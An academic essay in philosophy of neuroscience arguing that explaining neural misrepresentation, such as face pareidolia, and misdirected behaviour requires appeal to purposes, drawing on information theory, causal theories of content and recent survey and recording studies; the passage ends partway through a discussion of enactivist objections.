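# Why neural representations need a teleological account to explain misrepresentation and misdirected behaviour

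## Neural representation and what it means for one to be wrong

Face pareidolia is the experience of seeing a face in something that has none, such as an electrical socket, a tree trunk or a piece of fruit. It is one of the simplest examples of a neural representation that is wrong. A neural representation is a state or pattern of activity in a nervous system that stands for something, and that the nervous system uses as standing for it. On the usual view, certain activity in the visual cortex stands for a face. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what else a representation requires, and much of their disagreement is about error.

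Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, recorded brain activity while people looked at photographs of 32 objects with an illusory face, 32 similar objects without one, and 32 human faces. Twenty raters scored how easily they could see a face in each picture, from 0 to 10, and gave the illusory faces 6.3 on average, the similar objects 0.7 and the real faces almost 10. In brain scans of other volunteers, activity differed between the illusory faces and the similar objects in two regions that respond strongly to faces, one of them the fusiform face area on the underside of the brain, but not in a region for objects or a region for scenes. Magnetic recordings, which follow activity by the millisecond, showed that the signal separating illusory faces from ordinary objects peaked about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared,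 which is also when the signal for real faces first peaked. By about 250 milliseconds, the response to illusory faces had become much like the response to any other object.

The brain's response to a facelike socket is briefly much like its response to a face, and it seems to happen in the same tissue. Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 44 epilepsy patients. Of the recording sites that responded selectively to facelike objects, 89% also responded selectively to human faces, though the objects produced a much weaker signal.

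Wardle and colleagues call the illusion a natural error of face detection. Almost anyone would call it an error, but that judgement is hard to justify. Light from the socket reaches the retina, signals from the retina reach the cortex, and the neurons there fire as they normally do in response to that sort of pattern. Nothing in this process has broken, and a physiologist could describe the whole chain of causes without using the word "wrong". Sockets produce this activity in human brains much as fires produce smoke, and nobody thinks smoke is mistaken when it comes from a stage machine. We still need to explain what makes the activity an error about the socket rather than just another of its effects.

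Scientists have not settled what it means for a neural representation to be wrong. For *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 researchers, and overwhelming majorities of the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers agreed that cognition involves representations. One scenario in the survey described a brain area that responds to faces and, on a single occasion, responds to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were on average unwilling to say that the area had misrepresented the house, while philosophers were less reluctant. Respondents may have attributed the single response to noise, or they may not have counted the area's activity as a representation at all, since in the other scenarios they tended neither to agree nor to disagree that it was one. Either way, their reluctance is in tension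 with one of the few points philosophers of representation agree on, which is that a representation must be capable of misrepresenting. Favela and Machery point out that smoke carries information about fires, and tree rings about the ages of trees, but that neither can misrepresent anything.

### Vehicle, content and accuracy condition

The terms vehicle, content and accuracy condition make the question more exact, and they are easiest to learn from examples other than neurons. The vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing. In a town map that shows a bridge north of the church, it is the paper and ink. The content is what the vehicle represents as being so, which here is that the bridge is north of the church. The accuracy condition is how the world must be for the representation to be correct, so the bridge must actually be north of the church. Similarly, when someone says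 that the bridge is closed, the vehicle is a pattern of sound, the content is that the bridge is closed, and the accuracy condition is that it is closed at the time. Unlike a simple assertion, which is either true or false, a map can be more or less accurate, since it may misplace the bridge by a few metres or by half a mile.

A vehicle, such as the ink on a map, is neither right nor wrong by itself. It makes no sense to ask whether a map is accurate before settling what it is a map of. A poor map of one town might happen to fit the streets of another perfectly, but it would still be a poor map of the first.

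In a brain, the vehicle is a pattern of activity. It is an open question how large that pattern is, and researchers in the survey responded almost the same way whether the story was about one neuron or a whole area. In the socket case, the vehicle would be activity in the fusiform face area (or some larger pattern that includes it), the content that a face is present, and the accuracy condition that there is a face there. A misrepresentation is a representation that occurs when its accuracy condition is not met. The socket is not a face, so the activity misrepresents it.

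That verdict depends on having the content right, and nobody can read the content directly from an electrode recording. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from face cells in macaques, which are neurons in the visual cortex that respond selectively to faces. The cells responded to pictures of illusory faces, but mainly to the parts that serve as "eyes", and those parts did not need to be in a facelike arrangement. Human observers relied mainly on the arrangement. If the content of such a cell's activity is only that a certain sort of round part is present, then the cell's response to the socket is accurate, and the error must lie in some other activity that represents the whole face. These recordings are from monkeys, so they do not settle what the human fusiform face area represents, but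 they do show that revising the content can change which activity counts as mistaken, or whether any does.

Errors of this kind matter to neuroscience partly because they explain behaviour. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hand that closes on thin air as if a solid object were there. A reasonable guess is that some internal state had the effect it would have had if an object were within reach. The paper also describes people wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eye, who at first reach to the left for things on their right. This behaviour is misdirected because it suits the world as represented rather than the world as it is. It differs from clumsiness in that the reach may be smooth and well aimed, but at a place where the object isn't.

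Maps and assertions are helpful examples up to a point. The purposes of the people who draw and read a map fairly clearly settle what it is a map of and how accurate it needs to be. But nobody draws a pattern of neural firing or sits inside the head reading it. If such a pattern has an accuracy condition, that condition must come from somewhere in the organism, its history and its surroundings.

### Different standards for different states

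The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) lists the usual terms for assessing different kinds of mental state: beliefs are true or false, memories accurate or inaccurate, perceptions veridical or illusory, desires satisfied or unsatisfied, and motor instructions correctly or incorrectly executed. Which term applies depends on both the state's content and the facts. On a cloudy day, the belief that today is sunny is false, but the belief that today is hot might be true.

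When someone reaches for a cup, her perception that it is to her left is accurate if the cup is there now. Her memory that the cup was on the shelf last night is accurate if it was there then, even if someone has moved it since. Her belief that the cup is clean concerns something she may not be able to see. The motor command that sends her hand to the left differs from these because it specifies a movement that has not happened yet. If her arm jerks to the right, the fault is in the execution, and the command was not a mistake about where her arm was. If her arm goes where the command specified but the cup is not there, the command was carried out correctly and the error was in her perception. Desires resemble commands in this respect, since a thirsty person without water has an unsatisfied desire but has not made a mistake.

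This is a practical problem for experimenters as well as a question of terminology. Suppose a group of neurons fires whenever an animal is about to reach left. The firing could be a perception of something on the left, a memory of where something was, or a command to move there. The recording might look the same in each case, but the firing would count as wrong in quite different circumstances.

### The criteria of Baker, Lansdell and Kording

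Neuroscientists use the word "representation" for a great many things. Sixteen researchers, among them neuroscientists and philosophers, note in The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?* that its meaning runs from a simple correlation between a stimulus and a neural response to a model of the world that works offline, without input from the thing it models. One attempt to say what the word ought to require comes from Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, a preprint by a philosopher and two computational neuroscientists. They set out four criteria, each of which asks something different of an experiment:

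1. Correspondence: the activity correlates with the thing it represents. The experimenter has to vary that thing, record the activity and show that the two go together.
2. Causing behaviour: the activity makes a difference to what the animal does. The experimenter has to interfere with it, for instance by a lesion, by electrical stimulation or by switching neurons on and off with light, and show that the behaviour changes.
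3. Exclusivity: the activity makes its contribution alone, so that without it the behaviour fails. The experimenter has to rule out other activity that carries the same information and has the same effect.
4. Teleology: the activity serves a purpose, and the purpose settles which cases are misrepresentations. The experimenter has to say what the activity is for, and support that with evidence about the animal's evolutionary history or its goals.

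Baker and colleagues think typical experiments in systems neuroscience, the study of how circuits of neurons work together, meet the first criterion but usually fail to establish the second. The third is even harder to establish because it requires observing nearly the whole nervous system, which researchers can do only in small animals such as zebrafish larvae or the worm *C. elegans*.

The published version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022), reduces the four criteria to three: correlation, causal role and teleology. Exclusivity is no longer a separate criterion, though something of it perhaps survives in the requirement that a representation have a "characteristic effect on behavior". Dropping it seems sensible. If a brain had two parallel groups of neurons, either of them sufficient for the behaviour, it would be hard to count either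 group as the representation on a strict reading of exclusivity. The published version also words teleology a little differently, assigning the purpose first to the behaviour, and to the representation because the behaviour depends on it.

Teleology is the criterion most likely to strike a neuroscientist as out of place, and other lists omit it. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) also use the fusiform face area as their example, and sort the evidence under four headings. Sensitivity means that the activity carries information about faces; specificity, that it varies mostly when the face varies; invariance, that changes in position or lighting do not affect it; and functionality, that the rest of the brain uses it. Functionality concerns what the activity does downstream rather than what it is for, although the name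 suggests purpose. Pohl and colleagues set out to organise the kinds of findings that researchers already cite, so their list is not an argument against teleology, but it does suggest that those findings seldom include a purpose.

According to Baker and colleagues, researchers assume that neural systems have purposes, mostly without saying so. Those who look for neural signals of chemical gradients in *C. elegans* choose chemicals that matter to the worm's survival, and hardly anyone would dispute that choice. Researchers disagree more about the purpose of the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Some think it codes natural scenes efficiently, others that it prepares for object recognition, and others that it tracks how certain the evidence is. People who disagree about its purpose will probably also disagree about which of its responses are errors, and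 may not realise that this is the reason.

### What "teleological" means

"Teleological" comes from the Greek *télos*, an end or goal. On a teleological account of representation, what a state represents, and so when it is wrong, depends at least partly on functions or purposes. A part's function, in the everyday sense used here, is what the part is for, whether or not it succeeds. A heart is for pumping blood. It also makes a rhythmic sound that is useful to doctors, but making that sound is not its function. A part can also have a function that it is unable to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete the hormone melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. Saying that the gland is "supposed to" secrete melatonin describes the gland, as a biologist would, and doesn't imply that anyone has an obligation.

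A purpose does not require anyone's conscious intention, though it is a common misunderstanding that it does. Some purposes do depend on intentions, as when a laptop's trackpad is for moving the cursor because a designer meant it to be. But hearts have a purpose even though they had no designer and do not intend anything. A teleological account of the mind cannot rely on intentions to explain purposes, because an intention is itself a state with content, which is what the account is trying to explain. The terms used in the literature add to the confusion. Baker and colleagues write that "with no intention there can be no error", and Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, calls the possibility of error the mark of intentionality. But "intentionality" is the philosophers' term for being about something, and a pattern of firing can be about a face without anyone intending it to be.

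The second misunderstanding is that a purpose is a cause in the future, so that the blood a heart will pump tomorrow explains why the heart is there today. No current theory of function needs causes that work backwards in time. Some theories explain why the heart is there by what earlier hearts did that led to there being hearts now. Others explain it by how the body is organised at present and what the heart contributes to the body's goals.

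According to the argument from error to purpose, brain activity can be wrong only if it is supposed to correspond to the world in some way, and correlations and causes can't determine what that way is, however fully we describe them. Purposes can, so an explanation of misrepresentation, and of the behaviour it misdirects, has to include what the activity is for.

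## Why correlation and causal role cannot by themselves be in error

Most of the evidence that a brain area represents faces shows that its activity correlates with faces. If correlation were all there was to representation, neuroscientists could identify content from their recordings without asking what the activity is for, but a face response to an electrical socket could not be an error. It would only be an exception to the correlation. The same problem arises when philosophers replace correlation with causation, when neuroscientists measure information in bits, and when either group adds the activity's effects downstream in the brain.

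### Indication

The strictest version of going together comes from the philosopher Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. On this definition, a signal r carries the information that some thing s has the property F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. A reading on a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given that reading, the tank cannot be empty.

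Knowledge is a state with content, so a definition that mentions it is a poor starting point for explaining content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories gives a modified version that leaves knowledge out. A state of type R indicates a condition C if C obtains and if, as long as certain background conditions hold, the probability of C given R is 1. For the gauge, these background conditions would include a working float and intact wiring.

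Suppose the gauge reads a quarter full and the tank is empty. The reading guarantees fuel while the background conditions hold, so one of them must have failed. Perhaps a wire has come loose. The reading then doesn't indicate fuel, though it may indicate something about the wire. A driver who trusts the gauge is mistaken, and we may call the gauge faulty because its makers meant it to show the fuel level, but the gauge has not indicated anything false. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Feser (2010) recounts Dretske's example of a doorbell that rings because of a fault. We normally take a ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, but the faulty ring indicates only that current is flowing in the circuit, which is true.

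Dretske had reasons for requiring a probability of 1, though one might blame all this on that requirement. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought it a mistake, and it does look too strict for a noisy brain. But if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is heavy (also 0.91), but not the information that it is red and heavy, which might have a probability of only 0.83. Information would also be lost along a chain of signals even though every link passed it on. And if someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, so it is odd to say you have the information that it is.

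Someone interested only in representation could reject these reasons, since they concern knowledge, but lowering the threshold for correlation still wouldn't make error possible. If R occurs with C nine times in ten, the tenth case is an exception to a regularity, as when a stage machine produces smoke without fire. It is an error only if R was supposed to occur with C, and a 90 per cent rate doesn't establish that. R may also occur 99 times in a hundred with some broader condition, such as the presence of either C or D, and these rates provide no reason to prefer C as its content.

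### The disjunction problem

The crude causal theory of mental representation also leaves no room for error. It holds that a representation of type R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is what always causes Rs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and forms the type of belief that cats usually cause in her. Intuitively, Joan wrongly believes there is a cat. But a fox caused her belief, so cats are not the only things that cause beliefs of this type. On the crude theory, then, the belief's content can't be that there is a cat. At best it is that there is a cat or a small fox, which is true.

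Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because "a cat or a small fox" is a disjunction. It goes back to Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984). On this theory, anything that causes a representation becomes part of its content, so no representation can ever be in error.

Cummins, in *Covariance II*, a critical chapter on Fodor, gives two reasons why we can't explain the error by saying that foxes don't cause the belief reliably. The first is that reliability depends on how fully we describe the circumstances. If a cat seen from an odd angle in bad light has caused someone to think "dog", presumably the same cat would do so again under the same conditions. The second is that some errors are systematic. If someone always mistakes shrews for mice, shrews reliably cause her to think "mouse". On the view that reliable causes determine content, she has never been wrong about a shrew.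 I think the second reason matters more for neuroscience, because facelike sockets consistently produce a face response in almost everyone.

Look-alikes are only some of the unwanted causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* mentions LSD, brain tumours and implanted electrodes, any of which might set off the state that dogs normally cause. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" might also set it off, and thinking of a dog on hearing it is not an error, although no dog is present. Other unwanted causes lie between the dog and the state. When someone sees a dog, it affects the brain only through an image on the retina, and that image causes the state at least as constantly as dogs do. If the state represented the image, it would be correct about the fox too, because the fox produces an image of the right sort.

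Philosophers have proposed several ways to separate the causes that fix a state's content from its other causes, such as counting only those that operate in normal conditions, but none has won general agreement. Dretske came to hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, which adds a purpose to indication.

### Mutual information and a reversed signal

Neuroscientists seldom ask for certainty or for a single cause. They more often measure how far a neural response reduces uncertainty about a stimulus, and the usual measure is mutual information. Pohl and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2026, define it by way of entropy, which is the uncertainty about a variable s before anyone looks at the response:

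H(s) = −Σ p(sᵢ) log₂ p(sᵢ)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The conditional entropy H(s|r) is the average uncertainty about s that remains for someone who knows the response r. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

Take an object that is on the left or the right with equal chance, so that H(s) is 1 bit. A neural signal with two states matches the object's position 90 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the signal is still uncertain, but much less so:

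H(s|r) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The signal therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the object. If the signal is reversed, so that it matches the object's position only 10 per cent of the time, it still carries 0.53 bits, because the calculation uses the same two probabilities in the opposite order. But if the animal still reaches to whichever side the signal gives, its success rate falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent.

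| Signal matches the object's side | Mutual information | Reaches that find the object |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| 0% | 1 bit | 0% |

A signal that sends the hand to the wrong side every time carries as much mutual information about the object's location as one that always sends it to the correct side. The measure is working as intended, because an experimenter who knew about the reversal could find the object equally well with either signal.

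When I described the signal as matching the object, I took for granted what the signal stands for, which is what we wanted to find out. The neurons have two states, say fast and slow firing, and neither is marked "left". Fast firing matches an object on the left only if fast firing stands for left. The sign of a correlation coefficient doesn't settle this either. Reversing the signal changes the coefficient from 0.8 to −0.8, but the sign would also flip if the researcher numbered left as 0 instead of 1.

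Measuring information on a single occasion, instead of averaging over many, identifies errors only when the signal is usually right. Dretske objected to averages because we can average how much information a set of messages carries but not their content. There is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. The figure for one occasion is log₂ [p(sᵢ|rⱼ) / p(sᵢ)], which is positive when the signal made the object's actual position more probable and negative when it made it less probable. For the original signal, the figure is about 0.85 bits when the reach succeeds and −2.32 bits when it misses, so a negative figure marks an error. For the reversed signal, the figure is negative on the rare occasions when the reach succeeds, because a negative figure marks unusual occasions whether or not they are errors.

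Errors that occur most or all of the time may not be confined to contrived examples. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that objects might turn out to have no colours, in which case our experiences of their colour would be wrong in the same way each time. Mendelovici uses this possibility against the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Ruth Millikan. Millikan's theory is teleological, so a theory that appeals to functions doesn't automatically allow for reliable error.

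Glasses that flip the image entering the eye affect a person roughly as the reversal affected the signal. In *Use and usability*, Baker and colleagues compare someone who wears them with someone who doesn't. Both people's visual systems depend on an object's position to the same degree, so their internal states carry the same amount of information about it, but only the wearer reaches to the wrong side. The amount of information therefore doesn't support the natural explanation, which is that her visual system misrepresents where things are.

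The errors also need not last. Suppose the wearer practises until her hand goes to the right place. The glasses still flip the image, and the relation between the object and the activity in her retina may be the same as on the first day. Her reach is no longer an error because her brain now uses that activity differently.

### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort the ways researchers talk about representation into three levels. At Level 1, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for some goal, be in a format that some further system could read, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the information. The paper doesn't rank the levels, and a researcher studying the mathematical properties of a neural network may have no reason to go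 beyond Level 1. But misrepresentation is possible only at Levels 2 and 3.

The paper's main illustration is the fusiform face area. Suppose that facelike sockets and real faces produce the same activity there. At Level 1, the activity carries information about a disjunction, faces or facelike objects, and is correct about both. To get an error, the paper adds a task, such as identifying other humans. Faces, unlike sockets, matter to that task, so a face response to a socket fails to serve it.

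Whether a response counts as an error then depends on the task. The volunteers who rated Wardle and colleagues' photographs were asked how easily they could see a face in each object, and a face response to a socket helps with that task. The task may well be artificial, and the area may well be for finding people, but that is a claim about the area's purpose, which the recordings don't establish. Baker and colleagues say that Level 2 has no way to settle disagreements about which tasks to consider.

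Their other way of finding an error at Level 2 starts from the decoder, the method another system might use to read the activity. Real responses to faces and to facelike objects do differ, so a decoder can use those differences to try to tell them apart. A linear decoder adds up the activity of many neurons, each with a fixed weight, and compares the total with a threshold. If some sockets fall on the same side of the threshold as faces, they are misrepresented as faces relative to that decoder. A more powerful decoder might separate the two groups perfectly, and relative to that decoder there would be no error.

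Researchers often choose linear decoders because they are simple and because a single layer of neurons could plausibly do the same job. But this assumption about the brain can be too strict. The paper points out that a complicated enough decoder could read an object's identity from the retina, and that the rest of the visual system is such a decoder. The information is in the retina's activity, but only a system with the right decoder can use it. To judge whether the brain is in error, we should presumably consider the brain's own decoder, which brings us to Level 3.

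At Level 3 the researcher looks for the state that led to the mistaken behaviour, such as the hand closing on empty air. This explains the error better, because it concerns what happened in this brain rather than what a decoder could have done. It also needs different evidence, from lesions or stimulation. Stimulating the fusiform face area, for example, can make people see something facelike.

Whether behaviour counts as misdirected depends on the person's goals. Closing the hand on thin air counts as misdirected because it would have been apt if an object had been within reach, but what is apt depends on what the person is doing. It is a failure for someone trying to pick up a cup, but can be a good performance for a mime. The glasses raise a similar question about where the fault lies. Information about the object is relatively well preserved throughout the wearer's visual system, so Baker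 and colleagues suggest that one might describe the reach as a "misuse" of that information. Whether the signal is wrong or the reaching system misuses it seems to depend on which of them we assume is working normally.

Knowing the causal role of neural activity can leave open what the activity represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, responds to small dark moving spots and controls the strike at prey. Frogs reportedly also strike at cardboard cutouts that share only the general shape and movement of a worm. This is a case of misrepresentation if the activity represents food, but not if it represents a small moving object, and researchers still debate which it represents. Baker and colleagues conclude that claims about content at Level 3, as at Level 2, depend on hypotheses about the system's goals and what its parts contribute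 to them.

### Sensitivity and the neural code

Pohl and colleagues' scheme leads to the same place by a more mathematical route. They write s for the feature of interest, n for other features and r for the neural response, and define three of their four dimensions as proportions between 0 and 1:

- Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
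- Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the variation in the response that goes with the feature.
- Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s), which is 1 when other features account for none of the variation that is left once s is fixed.

Functionality, the use that the rest of the brain makes of the response, is causal and has no such formula.

In the left-right example, H(s) is 1 bit, so sensitivity is 0.53 for both the signal and the reversed signal. Specificity is also 0.53 for both, because each signal is in each of its two states half the time. Invariance doesn't distinguish the signals either, since swapping the names of two states changes nothing in the formula.

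Pohl and colleagues say that a person who is bad at telling trees apart may often represent a tree as a beech when it isn't one, and they treat this as a case of sensitivity well below 1. That fairly describes someone who guesses, but not someone who has learned the names "beech" and "hornbeam" the wrong way round and always mistakes each species for the other. In a wood that contains only those two species, her sensitivity to species is 1, yet she is wrong about every tree. Low sensitivity also needn't involve error, since a response may be uninformative because it is noisy.

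The paper comes closest to an account of error in a supplementary discussion of the neural code. Even if we know that some activity represents orientation, we need a mapping, g, from patterns of activity to angles to know which orientation a particular pattern represents. Suppose an experimenter shows someone a grating tilted 30 degrees to the right of vertical, and the person reports 25. The activity, r, may have misrepresented the grating, so that g(r) = 25°, or it may have represented the grating correctly, so that g(r) = 30°, and some later process interfered before the report.

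These are different errors in different parts of the brain, and which one occurred depends on which mapping is right. Sensitivity, specificity and invariance don't help identify the right mapping. Adding five degrees to every angle given by any candidate for g produces a rival mapping. The rival pairs patterns with angles just as uniquely, so it preserves exactly the same information, and it differs only in which angle it takes each pattern to represent.

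This leaves functionality, which Pohl and colleagues give a special role, since g is supposed to capture how later processes in the brain read the activity. But on this occasion, those processes produced a report of 25 degrees. If we fit the mapping to whatever report follows, then g(r) = 25° and interference can never happen, because any interference becomes part of how the brain reads the activity. If we fit it instead to whatever grating was shown, the activity can never misrepresent. To allow for both kinds of error, we have to separate the occasions on which later processes read the activity properly from those on which something interfered. The usual reading may not be the proper one, as the beech and hornbeam case illustrates, even though an experimenter with hundreds of trials would naturally choose it. Calling something "interference" also already assumes that something has gone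 wrong.

Pohl and colleagues don't set out to settle what a representation is, so none of this is a mistake on their part. An experimenter can still learn a good deal from their work about which neurons to look at, but has to supply the standard for calling a reading of 25 degrees an error.

### What causal role adds

A state's causal role consists of what causes it and what it causes. Considering effects improves on correlation alone because it rules out activity that carries information the brain never uses. But it doesn't solve the problem of error, because a state's effects don't determine how the world ought to be when the state occurs.

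A state's actual effects include its effects on the occasions we call errors. When the state makes the hand close on empty air, the closing is one of its effects, just as it is when the hand closes on a cup. If we fit the content to everything the state does, we get something like "a cup within reach, or nothing there". This is the disjunction problem again, with effects in place of causes. If we describe the effect more narrowly, as closing the hand at a certain place, then the state has that effect every time and never fails.

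Counting only some of a thing's effects as its causal role does not explain how it can be in error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often define a causal role as a select subset of the dispositions a thing actually has. On that definition, a thing can't have the role of doing something it has no disposition to do. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin would not be failing in its role, because it would no longer have that role. Similarly, if damaged neurons have begun to send the hand to the wrong side, doing so is now among their dispositions. A researcher who excludes the mistaken grasps from the neurons' role because they are mistaken is relying on the judgement that the role was meant to explain.

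An account based only on correlation and causal role is still incomplete, as a comparison of two imaginary animals shows. Both have the reversed signal, so when a wasp is nearby, fast firing goes with a wasp on the right nine times in ten, and slow firing with a wasp on the left. In both, fast firing moves the body left and slow firing moves it right. The first animal lives on wasps. It misses nine meals in ten and will not survive long, and we would naturally say that its fast firing misrepresents the wasp as being on the left. The second animal eats something else, and a wasp sting could kill it. It escapes nine times in ten, and its fast firing seems to represent correctly that the wasp is on the right.

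Suppose a neural signal correlates with wasps in the same way in two animals and has the same effect on their movements, but we count it as usually wrong in the first and usually right in the second. The later effects do differ, since the first animal goes hungry and the second avoids a sting. But hunger is just another effect, and it counts against the signal only if the animal was moving in order to eat.

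## The argument from error to purpose

The two wasp-sensing animals differ in what they are trying to do, and this seems to settle whose signal is usually wrong. The general version of this reasoning has five premises:

1. A representation has an accuracy condition, so it can be wrong.
2. Being wrong requires a standard that a state can miss while remaining a state of its kind.
3. What a state correlates with and what it causes set no such standard.
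4. What a state is supposed to do sets one.
5. Nothing else in nature sets one.

The conclusion is that neural representations need a teleological account.

An electrical socket can trigger the neural response to faces. If this activity represents a face, it misrepresents the socket, so it must have failed to do something it was supposed to do. Its correlations and effects do not make it a failure, but a purpose such as finding people would. If only a purpose can make it a failure, then anyone who calls the response an error is assuming that it has a purpose.

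The words "while remaining a state of its kind" are needed because a representation must still be a representation when it is wrong, just as a map with a misplaced bridge is still a map of the town. Indication doesn't allow for this kind of error. A gauge reading that doesn't guarantee fuel doesn't indicate fuel at all, just as a four-sided figure isn't a triangle, even a defective one.

Baker and colleagues make most of the argument in their 2021 preprint, where they explain their fourth criterion, teleology. They write that claims about representation typically entail "a standard that actual representations can fall short of", which gives the first premise and most of the second. The rest of the second comes from their remark that this standard is "integral to the kind of thing the map or assertion is". For the third premise, they suppose that some neural activity N corresponds with a feature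 F and helps to produce behaviour. Tracking another feature, G, might usually work as well, so they ask what justifies the claim that N ought to track F in particular.

In one of their own examples, many animals flee from a dark shape that quickly grows larger. Activity in the animals' brains correlates with that pattern of light (G) and reliably leads to flight. But patterns of light aren't dangerous, and most researchers assume that the animal represents something worth fleeing from, such as a predator (F). A false alarm does the animal little harm, while missing a predator may kill it, so the activity could well occur more often without a predator than with one. It would then correlate best with the shape, yet we would still call most of its occurrences false alarms.

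Baker and colleagues' fourth premise is that a view about what the activity is for can separate the successes from the errors. They conclude that calling N a representation "ultimately requires a commitment to a teleological framework". This follows only with a fifth premise, which they more or less take for granted, that nothing except a purpose could provide the missing basis.

### Representations that cannot be wrong

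Researchers who call any informative state a representation reject the first premise. In *Use and usability*, Baker and colleagues describe odd results of this usage. Under this usage, causes and effects represent each other, and a simple cell in the primary visual cortex represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of visual texture, all at once. Hallucinations are even harder to fit in. They are about as clear a case of misrepresentation as there is, but it isn't clear what in the world a hallucinating brain's activity would be carrying information about.

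None of this makes the usage illegitimate, and the argument doesn't apply to it. But a researcher can't show that some activity represents a face in this informational sense and then explain someone's mistake by saying that the activity misrepresented a socket as a face. The first premise is best read as referring to the kind of representation that can explain mistakes.

The evidence doesn't show that neuroscientists already mean this by the word. Before running their survey, Favela and Machery predicted that scientists would on average be willing to call a face area's response to a house a misrepresentation, and the prediction failed. In another scenario, they told some participants only that a brain area's activity correlated perfectly with a stimulus, and told others that the area also belonged to a wider network. The extra information had no detectable effect on whether participants said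 that the activity represented the stimulus. This wasn't a test of teleology, because the extra information concerned what the area contributes to the network rather than what the area is for. Favela and Machery suspect that neuroscientists are unsure what representation requires, rather than committed to the view that correlation is enough.

A different difficulty is that some contents cannot be false. Nobody who believes that seven is prime, or who thinks "I exist", is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the requirement of possible error only to representational states of "most kinds". One way to repair the premise is to require only that some states in a family can be false, not that every one can. Someone who can believe that seven is prime can use the same concepts to believe, falsely, that nine is prime. The belief about seven still has an accuracy condition, but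 one that is always met. This repair weakens the argument only slightly, because the neural activity at issue concerns things like faces and predators, which may be absent.

### Whether the standard belongs to the brain or the observer

A gardener who wants a plain lawn counts clover as a weed, but that standard is the gardener's, and nothing in the clover makes it a weed. If neural errors were like weeds, the response to the socket would be wrong only relative to some scientist's interests. The second premise would still be true, because the activity would fail to meet a standard, but we would learn nothing about the brain from it.

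Some philosophers hold roughly this view. Frances Egan treats content as an "informal gloss" that theorists put on a cognitive process. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) sets out a dilemma that might lead to such a view. If we can't work out a state's content without knowing what the cognitive activity accomplishes, the activity provides the explanation, rather than the content. If we can explain the activity without meanings imposed by the experimenter, we have no reason to bring in content. Downey (2017), in *Predictive processing and the representation wars*, defends a fictionalist version, on which there are no representations but scientists may be unable to do without talking about them.

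On these views, the argument from error could at most show something about how scientists describe brains. One reason to resist them is that some failures don't depend on anyone's description. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image will miss the cup, and still want it, whether or not a scientist is in the room. But a fictionalist could accept that her reach fails independently of any observer and still deny that a state inside her head was wrong.

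Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, apply the worry about observers to purpose itself. Following the philosopher Mark Bickhard, they object to theories that explain purpose by evolutionary history. A frog may have a certain neuron because similar neurons in its ancestors fired at flies, but this history lies outside the frog, and only an observer can grasp it. To do so, the observer must already represent the neuron, the flies and the past relation between them. Explaining the frog's representation would then depend on the observer's, which would need another observer to explain it, and so on without end. They conclude that a state is supposed to indicate snakes only if the system itself could, at least in principle, discover that what it took for a snake was a rope.

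The regress starts only if a standard has to be grasped in order to exist, and there is little reason to think it does. A damaged pineal gland fails to secrete melatonin whether or not anyone knows what the gland is for. Likewise, a frog's ancestry is a fact about the frog even if nobody studies it. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya also object that past events have no causal role inside the present frog, but that objection concerns what content explains, not who sets the standard. Their own requirement seems too strong for simple animals. Under it, a frog that snapped at dots on a screen all its life, and could never find out that they weren't flies, would never have made a mistake.

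The argument needs a stronger second premise than the one listed. The standard has to apply to the brain whether or not anyone uses it.

### Whether functions give truth conditions

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that natural selection gives brain states functions, but deny that this gives them content. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they describe a state that evolution has favoured because some feature of the world reliably causes it and because it tends to have certain effects. They argue that it doesn't follow that the state has the function of representing that "things stand thus and so", since its function may only be to guide the animal's responses. A frog's visual activity could direct the tongue at flies without having any true or false content about flies. Hutto and Myin use the term "hard problem of content" for the problem of explaining how states that guide responses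 could come to be true or false, and think that only creatures with certain social practices have states with content.

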